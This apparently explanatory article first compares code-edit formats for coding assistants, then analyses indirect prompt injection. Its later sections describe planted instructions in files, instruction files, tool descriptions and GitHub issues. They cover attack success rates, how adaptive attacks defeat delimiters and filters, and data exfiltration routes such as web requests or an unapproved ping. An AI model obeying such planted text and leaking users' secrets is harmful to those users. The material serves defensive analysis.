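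The patch takes fewer tokens than the replacement because it contains the context only once. This matters less for larger changes: when the model replaces a 50-line block, the replacement takes 1,120 tokens and the patch takes 1,060. In a 10-line file, rewriting the whole file takes only 100 tokens, fewer than a replacement with three lines of context on each side.

### Training one model on each format

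Cost is only useful to compare if the edits work. Cheng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with about seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each format. All the copies learned from the same edits, with the answers converted into the format in question. The tests were short Python tasks, some with written instructions and some in which the model had to fix code that failed its tests. The researchers also repeated the experiment with two other models. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved:

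| Format | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole code, no fine-tuning | 35.35 | 48.70 | 53.81 |
| Whole code | 52.21 | 57.07 | 63.89 |
| Line-numbered diff without context | 7.44 | 14.07 | 23.08 |
| Same, with numbered source code | 26.46 | 31.13 | 42.62 |
| Unified diff | 26.46 | 33.15 | 41.95 |
| Same, with numbered source code | 29.87 | 37.66 | 48.54 |
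| Context-based diff, shortest unique context | 39.98 | 45.68 | 54.42 |
| Context-based diff, at least three lines | 48.92 | 54.43 | 62.16 |
| BlockDiff | 50.64 | 55.98 | 64.11 |
| FuncDiff | 50.79 | 57.32 | 64.89 |
| FuncDiff or whole code, as the model chooses | 52.55 | 57.95 | 64.68 |

Formats with line numbers did badly even when the model could copy the numbers from the source code. The researchers' patch program made this worse because, unlike the standard `patch` program, it applied each hunk at the stated line without checking the context, so almost every line-numbered diff applied, but many left broken code. Context-based diffs failed to apply more often, usually because the quoted text was not unique. This kind of failure is better in an assistant because the harness can return an error and the model can try again.

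The arrangement of the lines also mattered. With the 7B model, the context-based diff scored 54.43 when it gave the whole old block followed by the whole new block, and 55.90 as a search/replace block. When it mixed context, removed and added lines, as unified diffs and V4A do, the score fell to 45.13. An ordinary unified diff, which has nearly the same lines under a header with line numbers, scored 33.15. Relying on line numbers therefore seems to have lowered the score by about 12 points, and mixing old and new lines by about 9 more.

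BlockDiff and FuncDiff are the researchers' own formats. To prepare the BlockDiff training data, they used a parser to find the smallest loop, condition or function that contained each change, and the hunk covered all of it. FuncDiff hunks cover whole functions instead. If the block's text occurs more than once in the file, the hunk grows to include neighbouring blocks until its text is unique. For the change to `invoice()`, a FuncDiff hunk would contain the three old lines of the function and the three new ones. The harness applies the hunk by ordinary text replacement, so it doesn't need a parser.

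Cheng and colleagues think these formats work better because models learned mostly from complete pieces of code, so fragments are harder for them to write. That is plausible, but whole functions also make longer and more distinctive anchors, which could also explain the result. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The last row of the table shows AdaEdit, which trains a model to reply with either a diff or the whole code, whichever is shorter, and to begin the reply with a label for the format. The FuncDiff version was shorter in only 19% of training examples, so the model learned mostly from whole code. That may be one reason its accuracy stayed close to that of whole-code generation.

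When BlockDiff was the alternative, the fine-tuned 7B model chose the format that used fewer tokens 91.02% of the time. GPT-5, with instructions and one example in its prompt, did so 56.51% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 25.34% of the time, largely because it kept writing ordinary unified diffs that did not apply. The two larger models were given one example rather than fine-tuned, so these results are weak evidence of what they could learn. But a harness developer should not expect a model to work out unaided which format uses fewer tokens.

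On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, whole-code generation solved 39.75% and used an average of 648 tokens. FuncDiff with the adaptive choice solved 40.69% and used 482 tokens, 26% fewer. Cheng and colleagues report savings of over 30% on longer code. But the longest code in their tests had 2,133 tokens, about half the length of the 400-line billing.py. The savings should be larger on longer files, but accuracy might drop.

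### Writing a diff when the new code is known

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tests the notation by itself, with three tasks built from 1,000 real edits in five programming languages. In the first task ("apply"), the model receives the old code and a diff and writes the new code. In the second ("anti-apply"), it receives the new code and the diff and writes the old code. In the third, it receives both versions and writes the diff. The third task is closest to what an assistant does, but an assistant's model must also decide what the new code should be.

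The table gives the percentage of exact results, ignoring blank lines, with unified diffs (U) and search/replace blocks (S):

| Model | Apply, U | Apply, S | Anti-apply, U | Anti-apply, S | Write diff, U | Write diff, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95 | 97 | 82 | 87 | 82 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 81 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89 | 94 | 81 | 84 | 78 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 95 | 34 | 85 | 72 | 88 |
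| GPT-4o | 86 | 94 | 85 | 94 | 41 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 37 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84 | 92 | 87 | 85 | 23 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 | 75 | 65 | 71 | 6 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 16 | 22 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

Every model in the table did best at the writing task with search/replace blocks, except GPT-4.1-nano, which almost never got them right. The smaller models were much better at applying a diff than at writing one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that small open models struggle with every format. These models' absolute scores are low throughout, but the 7B model still did more than four times as well with search/replace.

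Line numbers helped GPT-4.1 here. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the hunk headers with dots, its score fell from 81% to 69%, even though their patch program ignored the numbers where it did not need them. They suggest that the numbers help a model keep its hunks in order, and that diffs without them are unfamiliar to it. Together with the results of Cheng and colleagues, this suggests that line numbers are harmful mainly when the harness relies on them. Replacing the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, and marking context lines CON, lowered GPT-4.1's score to 8%.

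Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, found a similar ranking at Meta. They counted a task as solved if a failing test passed after the edit. On 210 tasks with detailed instructions, Llama-405B solved 53% with search/replace, 30% with unified diffs and 26% with a bare list of numbered changes.

Search/replace has the better record overall, but unified diffs did better in at least one reported case. Glukhov and colleagues cite a report from Aider that switching GPT-4 Turbo from search/replace to unified diffs reduced unhelpful output and raised the model's scores.

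### Line tags

String replacement and context patches both require the model to copy old code accurately. Line tags, also known as hashline, remove that requirement. When the harness returns a file, it puts a line number and a short hash of the line's text in front of each line:

```
5:c2|def invoice(amount):
6:7d|    rate = 0.20
7:e4|    return amount * (1 + rate)
```

The model can then send an edit that replaces line `6:7d` with `    rate = 0.21`. The harness hashes the current line 6 and rejects the edit if the result isn't `7d`. The new line and its tag take perhaps 15 tokens of output, however long the file is. But the hashes add tokens to every read, 800 for a 400-line view if each hash takes two.

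The check is good but incomplete. The tool in *hashline edit*, the documentation of one such harness, makes each hash from two characters in a set of 16, so a changed line has about a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its old hash. Repeated lines are a larger problem. In `billing.py`, lines 2 and 6 contain the same text, so they have the same hash if it depends on the text alone. If the user adds four lines at the top of the file, the rate in `quote()` moves to line 6, the tag `6:7d` still matches, and the harness edits the wrong function. Checking the file's modification time would catch this.

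In February 2026 the security researcher Can Bölük published a test of line tags, *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. He took files from React, a JavaScript library, introduced small bugs such as a reversed condition, and gave each model a description of the bug. Sixteen models attempted 180 tasks, three times with each of three edit formats (patches, exact replacement and line tags). A fix counted if it restored the original file.

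Patches did worst for nearly every model, and line tags matched or beat exact replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with line tags. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer made repeated attempts.

Line tags showed their largest gains over patches, which suit models that have learned the format. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time. A developer who already uses exact replacement would probably gain much less from line tags. *pi linehash edit*, the page of a similar tool, counts 14 of the 16 models as better with line tags than with patches, but it also warns that the test's author, Bölük, had written a line-tag tool himself. He maintains oh-my-pi, the harness used in the test, and added line tags to it.

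A small replication gave mixed results. For nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, the question was whether to make line tags the default in a new harness. Three models each attempted 20 tasks in three languages, once with each format. Adding up the three models gives these totals:

| Language | Solved with exact replacement | Solved with line tags |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
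| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The whole difference comes from the Python tasks, and more than half of it from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 19 of them with replacement and 14 with line tags. The line-tag results also came from earlier runs. nwyin points out that Bölük's harness returned language-server errors, which gave models a chance to repair bad edits, while the replication had no such feedback. Either difference could have affected the results, and nwyin says the replication was not statistically rigorous.

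The replication also tested tolerant matching. nwyin's harness accepted old text with different outer whitespace or equivalent Unicode characters, and recorded each time this rescued an edit. It recorded no rescues across 114 successful edits and 20 failed ones. In about 11 of the failures, the model had invented the old text, and in about 8 it had included line numbers that were not in the file. A tool could easily detect the line numbers and explain the mistake in its error message. The sample is too small to show that tolerant matching is useless, but Bui's claim that it resolved most edit failures in OpenDev does not generalize to every model and harness.

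### Addressing code by name

In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the names of functions and classes as anchors. A parser turns the file into a syntax tree, in which each function, class and method is a node, and the model names the node it wants to change. With simplified parameter names, the change to `invoice()` would be:

```json
{"name": "edit_code",
 "input": {"path": "billing.py", "operation": "replace",
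  "target": "invoice",
  "new_code": "def invoice(amount):\n    rate = 0.21\n    return amount * (1 + rate)"}}
```

The tool finds the node, adjusts the indentation, and saves the file only if the result has no syntax errors. The duplicate rate line in `quote()` causes no trouble. The model does not quote any old code, but it has to write out the whole function. At 10 tokens a line, changing one line of a 50-line function takes 500 tokens, compared with 140 for string replacement. The two formats use the same number of tokens when the function has 14 lines. Deleting a function takes very few tokens, since the model gives only its name.

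Kim and colleagues compared this interface, which also includes a tool for reading code by name, with SWE-agent's text-based tools on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Text tools, solved (%) | CODESTRUCT, solved (%) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 67.2 | −19.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 62.0 | −32.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6 | 40.4 | +40.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2 | 66.2 | −12.1 |
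| Qwen3-32B | 14.8 | 16.0 | −17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 13.0 | −38.1 |

GPT-5's gain is six tasks, which could be noise, but GPT-5-nano's is far too large for that. GPT-5-nano ended 233 of the 500 tasks without changing the code when it used the text tools, and only 36 when it used CODESTRUCT. With CODESTRUCT it worked longer before stopping, which also explains the higher cost.

It is harder to credit the gains to the edit format itself. Removing the structured editing tool lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 1.4 points and raised its costs by 38.7%. Removing the structured reading tool instead lowered the score by 5.2 points, to below what the model scored with ordinary text tools. The reading tool seems to have mattered more for solving tasks, and the editing tool mainly saved money. Kim and colleagues did find 76–88% fewer edit errors per task for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder.

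On CodeAssistBench, a set of 135 conversations about code in seven languages, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points. A gain of 0.8 points is about one task. The approach also works only on files that the parser can read, so an assistant that edits prose, logs or a program with an existing syntax error would still need a text-based tool.

### A second model to merge the edit

Developers can also let the main model write a loose draft and have a smaller model work it into the file:

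```python
def invoice(amount):
    rate = 0.21
    # ... rest unchanged ...
```

A merge model is trained to treat the comment as a reference to the existing lines. Drafts containing such comments don't meet the formal definition of an edit format, because no fixed rule turns every draft into the right file.

According to *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), the appeal of drafting an edit for a small model to merge is that the draft can be mostly new code, whereas replacements and diffs must repeat old code to mark where the change goes. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter merge model, trained on real code changes, that writes out the complete updated file. Its developers report faster merging in their own product. According to Bölük, the company behind the code editor Cursor fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model for the same job.

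In the billing.py example, the main model would write about 30 tokens and the merge model 4,000. This is worthwhile if the smaller merge model is much faster and cheaper. But the merge model can also drop or alter a line, as any model can when it rewrites a file, and the error may never appear in the main model's context. The harness should compare the merged file with the original and return the differences to the main model to check.

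Maddila and colleagues at Meta instead have their main model write an instruction in ordinary language, which a second model turns into search/replace blocks. The harness can then reject a block whose old text does not match the file. It could not make this check if the second model returned a merged file.

### Matching the format to the model

Most of these comparisons don't separate how suitable a format is from how much the model was trained on it. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on V4A, for example. When Glukhov and colleagues asked it for a unified diff without describing the format, it wrote V4A in more than half of the cases, and only 34% of its answers were exactly right. Describing unified diffs in the system message raised that share to 76%.

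Meta's second model shows the same effect. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta fine-tuned it on search/replace. With detailed instructions, it solved 51% of the tasks in that format, almost as many as the much larger Llama-405B. With unified diffs, it solved 23%, seven percentage points fewer than Llama-405B, so a developer who tested only that format would have underrated the smaller model.

Cheng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by fine-tuning models in the same way for every format, so their results are the best guide to which format a developer should train a new model on. The results are less useful for choosing a tool for an existing commercial model, where the vendor's training may matter more than the format's merits.

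Some harnesses therefore choose the edit format according to the model. Aider chooses from 13 formats, according to Rombaut, and OpenCode chooses between string replacement and a patch tool. This takes more code and testing, but if a harness supports models from several vendors, a single format would be unfamiliar to some of them. When it isn't known which format a model handles best, exact string replacement is a sensible first choice. It did well in most of the tests, and when it fails, it usually produces an error message instead of a wrong edit.

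The failure rates probably don't apply to the models of late 2026. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned small models from 2024 and earlier, and Glukhov and colleagues tested models without extended reasoning and gave each a single attempt. An assistant can retry after an error, so a weak format may now make it use more time and tokens more often than it makes it fail the task. The differences between formats were also often smaller than those between models. In nwyin's test, Gemini 3 Flash solved 54 of 60 tasks with exact replacement and GPT-4.1-mini solved 37, while switching to line tags changed each model's total by at most five tasks.

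The token arithmetic and the ambiguity of two identical lines in billing.py do not depend on the model. The other findings may, so a developer can run a new comparison whenever the model changes. Bölük spent about $300 on his comparison.

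## How text in a file becomes an instruction

Suppose that billing.py contains a comment above the rate in `invoice()`:

```python
def invoice(amount):
    # When changing this rate, change the one in quote() too.
    rate = 0.20
```

The user asked for a new rate in `invoice()` and nowhere else. A good programmer would take the comment seriously, or at least ask the user about it, if a colleague wrote it, but the assistant should ignore it if a stranger wrote it to cause trouble. The comment's text is the same in both cases, and the tool result does not show who wrote it or whether the user trusts that person.

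Prompt injection is called indirect when the planted instructions are in material that the model reads during a task. The attacker puts them where an assistant is likely to read them, and needs no access to the user's computer. When a user gives the assistant an ordinary task, the model reads the planted instructions and follows them in its next tool call. The harness checks the call as usual and runs it. The model may also finish the user's task, so its final answer can look normal.

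Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, describe the model's input as several texts joined together. With simpler names, their formulas are:

```
input   = system message + user message + earlier replies + context
context = context + tool result
```

The second formula applies after every tool call. Commercial interfaces label the parts of the input, and developers can train models to treat them differently. But the labels are also input, so they change how likely each reply is without preventing a tool result from affecting the next call. Blocking that effect entirely would make the tools useless, because the model needs the text of billing.py to write its edit.

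Database programs solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) points out that language models lack this kind of systematic isolation. A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because users often ask an assistant to follow the setup steps in a README or work through a list of tasks.

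### Where planted text can enter

| Entry point | What the model receives | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | Code, comments, documents, logs | Anyone who contributed to the project or sent the user a file |
| File names | Names in a listing | Anyone who can add a file, including the author of a downloaded package |
| Search results | Matching lines, often from files the model never opens | The same people |
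| Web pages | The page's text, including comments and hidden text | Anyone who can publish or comment there |
| Tool descriptions | Text in the tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool server |
| Instruction files | Project rules that the harness loads automatically | Whoever wrote or last changed the file |

Some of these people are less obvious. If the billing program logs the names that customers type into a form, any customer can put text into `logs/app.log`. Attackers can also use bug reports. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an attack that hid instructions in a GitHub issue, which the assistant read through an MCP server. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), Mozilla's 0DIN security programme demonstrated with Claude Code that a repository used in an attack can look harmless to a person who inspects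 it.

A tool's description can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool, because the harness usually puts the description in the system message, next to the developer's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a survey of open-source components by the security vendor Ox Security. Prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious text in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, and in 26% of the flagged skills, which are packages of instructions for assistants. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they do not measure how common the problem is overall.

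Instruction files, such as Cursor's `.cursorrules`, are the most awkward case. The model has good reason to follow them because they exist to give it instructions, but they often arrive with a downloaded repository, and developers also copy them from public collections.

### Tests on coding assistants

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants obey a malicious instruction file. The researchers prepared 314 attacks, each meant to make the assistant run a particular command, using 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. They set Cursor and GitHub Copilot to run commands without asking the user and planted the attacks in instruction files for five real projects. They then asked the assistant to reorganise the code and recorded the commands it ran.

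When Cursor chose the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues compared editors and models on one of the five:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4 |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1 |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2 |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 |

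Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness seems to matter as well as the model. The researchers ran each test only once, but a 36-point gap over 314 attacks is unlikely to be due to chance.

The overall rates should be interpreted with caution. An attack counted as successful even if the assistant ran only part of the command, although a manual check found that 89.6% of successful attacks ran in full. Many commands only gathered information, such as the names of environment variables, and these succeeded 91.1% of the time in Cursor's automatic mode. Commands that sent data elsewhere succeeded 55.6% of the time. In a follow-up with 20 attacks, between 0 and 19 succeeded depending on the wording around the command, while changing the user's request had little effect.

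The study used software from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) presents the same results, not a second measurement, and attributes them to "a fundamental architectural flaw".

Xie and colleagues tested a different entry point, a malicious tool that the user has installed. They tried it on six coding assistants and a chat program, with ten manual attempts for each combination of assistant and model. In one version of the attack, the planted text was only in the tool's description. In the other, it was in both the description and the tool result. The table gives the number of attempts in which the assistant ran the attacker's command, for three of the six models:

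| Assistant | Text planted in | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Cursor | Description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Trae | Description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Windsurf | Description | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | Both | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Copilot | Description | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both | 10 | 3 | 4 |
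| Claude Code | Description | 0 | – | – |
| | Both | 9 | – | – |

Across these combinations, 13 of 160 attempts succeeded with the malicious description alone, and 113 of 160 succeeded with both the description and a malicious result. An assistant that resists a malicious description may therefore still follow a malicious result. The chat program never ran the command because it had no tool for doing so.

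Claude Sonnet 4 was easier to attack than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all four assistants where the researchers tested both models. They suggest that the newer model was better at carrying out complicated tasks, including those set by an attacker.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Liu and colleagues tested every assistant with the same fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the model responds. Adaptive tests are usually more informative, because a model can do well on a fixed set when its developers have already dealt with those attacks.

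Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports both kinds of test. The fixed test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic selected from a red-teaming competition because they worked on several models. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
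| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

Anthropic ran this comparison, so the results should be read with some caution, but it built the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other model developers. It tested its own models without additional safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, a planted text read by 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times if they all ran Opus 5 and about 310 times if they all ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

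For the adaptive test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic also repeated the test with probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. These are the results for models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Successful attempts (%) | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes (%) | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
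|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 23 of 40 | 2.09 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 13 of 40 | 0.18 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 8 of 40 | 0.41 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 7 of 40 | 0.09 | 5 of 40 |

About 45 of the 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but those successes were spread over 13 scenarios, almost a third of the total. If an attacker can keep trying, the number of scenarios with at least one success matters more than the overall success rate.

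Shade had learned to attack earlier models in these same scenarios, and Anthropic then used it on the new ones. An attacker that adapted to Opus 5 might do better. But real attackers seldom know exactly what task the assistant will have, and 200 attempts could attract attention.

A model that resists prompt injection when coding may not resist it in other uses. In Anthropic's browser test, Mythos 5 without safeguards followed planted text in 29.7% of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, but that when the model operated a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

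Opus 5 had no failures in the browser test's 129 scenarios when Anthropic combined the probes with a check on outgoing tool calls. This is a very good result, but a sample of 129 could still miss a weakness that affects 2% of such scenarios. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported there.

### Delimiters, filters and stated rankings

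The simplest defence is to put untrusted text between delimiters and tell the model to treat it as data. Hermes does something similar when it marks web results as untrusted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested a delimiter method called spotlighting, along with prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search raised this to more than 95% for both methods. Participants in a separate exercise found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

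An attacker who knows the delimiter can include it in the planted text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked section. A harness can prevent this by choosing a random delimiter each time. But the model still reads the text between the delimiters, and a persuasive instruction there can influence it.

A harness can also scan tool results for a list of suspicious phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. This takes little computation and catches careless attacks, but an attacker who knows the list can use other words. Liu and colleagues removed openly hostile language from their attacks, and the remaining text read much like ordinary technical instructions. A filter can also block harmless text. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a security article that quotes the listed phrases.

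Trained detectors can recognise more than a list of phrases can, and Anthropic's probes clearly reduced successful attempts against Opus 5, but detectors are still not reliable against every attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight published defences tested. Detectors can also remove data the assistant needs. PromptGuard, a detector described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), discards any document it flags. In one test it blocked most attacks, but the assistant completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks because of the missing data.

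Developers can also rank sources of instructions in the system message, for example by giving the user's request precedence over anything in a tool result. Xie and colleagues reproduce one such rule, that descriptions from MCP servers must not alter the assistant's security rules. They credit Claude Code's strict policies for its resistance to malicious descriptions, but nine of ten attacks worked when the attacker also used the tool result. They did not test the same assistant with and without a ranking, so the experiment does not show how much the policies helped.

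A ranking also depends on the model identifying which source a text came from and whether it conflicts with the user's request. The comment in billing.py might conflict with the request, or it might supply information the user forgot to mention. A ranking would also normally place instruction files above other files, which gives text planted in them more authority.

### Training against injection

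Developers can train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to continue with the user's task. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 resisted injection much better than Opus 4.8, which suggests that changes to the model itself can help a great deal, though Anthropic does not separate the effect of training against injection from other improvements.

Training a model on more examples of attacks does not always make it safer. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained a copy of it on each attacker's successful attacks. They tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already worked. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks failed on as many as 19 tasks, while the one trained on 4,282 failed on at most 11. With only 40 tasks, the difference could partly be chance,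 but the larger collection also produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four setups tested. The researchers think many of the attacks in the larger collection were the same trick in different words.

The PIPETTE system rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. That increase is encouraging because models trained in other ways sometimes learn to abandon the task whenever the data looks suspicious. But attackers that revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 difficult tasks.

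Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text, but no test can cover every text an attacker might write. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Checks outside the model can be more dependable when they have something specific to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Software can search a reply for a known password, but it has no comparable way to tell that the user did not want 0.21 in `quote()`.

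## How each permission adds to the damage an injection can do

If some planted texts will always get past the defenses, the damage depends on what the assistant has permission to do. The same hostile README in the billing.py project could make one assistant give a wrong answer and another send the user's passwords to a stranger.

### The confused deputy

The assistant normally runs under the user's account, so it can open whatever the user can open. When the model follows the instructions planted in the README, the harness carries them out with the user's authority, even though the stranger who wrote them has no access to the user's computer.

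Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*. The essay tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

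The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using when opening a file. Rejecting every file name in SYSX would have been a poor fix, because some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

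Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Under this system, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing records would not have a capability for them.

The path in an assistant's tool call may come from the user's request or from the README, and the harness receives the same call either way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised. Iyer and Babu's *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) calls assistants built on language models confused deputies "by construction".

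Capabilities would solve only part of the problem. If the user gave the assistant a capability for billing.py alone, the planted text could not make it access any other file, but could still make it change the rate in `quote()`, because that edit needs the same permission as the one the user wanted. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates protection from these attacks to information-flow integrity, which is roughly the rule that untrusted input must not influence trusted data. A language model breaks this rule in ordinary use, since any tool result can affect its next call.

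### Reachable effects

Let G be the set of permissions an assistant holds. Its reachable effects, R(G), are everything that some sequence of permitted tool calls could bring about, including what other programs and people could then do with the results. R(G) describes what is possible if the model follows planted text completely, however unlikely that is. A new permission p adds these effects:

```
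Δ(p | G) = R(G ∪ {p}) \ R(G)
```

Here `G ∪ {p}` is the old set with p added, and the backslash removes the effects that were already reachable. Since an extra permission never makes an existing effect impossible, it also holds that:

```
R(G ∪ {p}) ⊇ R(G) ∪ R({p})
```

A model with both G and p can do everything that each allows separately, and sometimes more. For example, let G be permission to read the workspace and p permission to make web requests. With G alone, the model can read a password in `settings.local` but has no way to send it, and with p alone, it can contact any website but has no file contents to send. With both, it can send the password to a stranger.

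A permission can also add almost nothing, because the danger it adds depends on which permissions the assistant already has. For example, if an assistant already has an unrestricted shell with network access, a separate web tool barely changes R(G).

Reviewing permissions one at a time will miss their combinations, and ten permissions form 45 pairs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends this argument to companies that run many assistants. In its model, one assistant can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An assistant that cannot open the payroll files might still be able to approve another's access to them. A connection in the model means that influence is possible, not that any data has moved.

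Adding up scores for individual tools has the same weakness. Iyer and Babu give a tool 0 points if it only reads or searches, 1 if it makes reversible changes and 4 if its effects are irreversible or visible outside. A file reader and a search tool would score 0 together, even if the search tool sent its queries to the web and could leak the password in one. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels do not capture tools that become dangerous in combination.

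### One README and six sets of permissions

Suppose a user asks the assistant to raise the rate in `invoice()` and to follow the project's README, but someone has added a hostile instruction to the README. To find the worst case for each set of permissions, assume the model obeys that instruction completely.

A model with only a calculator can't open the README, so the user must have pasted it into the conversation. The planted text could make the model give a wrong total or recommend the wrong rate. If the calculator accepts only arithmetic, the injection can do no further damage, but a calculator built on `eval` could run code.

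With permission to read the workspace, the model could also open `settings.local` and `logs/app.log`. Their contents would enter the conversation and reach the company that runs the model, but they could reach the attacker only if the program that displays the answer has an outbound channel of its own. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can be enough to send stolen data out.

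If the assistant can also make web requests, an injection can have it send the files directly to the attacker. The web tool does not need an upload function, because the address of a requested page can contain text from the files. Developers can easily miss an outbound channel. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 attacks on real products. In one, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but mistakenly allowed `ping`, a program for testing connections, without approval. Text hidden in a code file could make the assistant use `ping` to leak keys.

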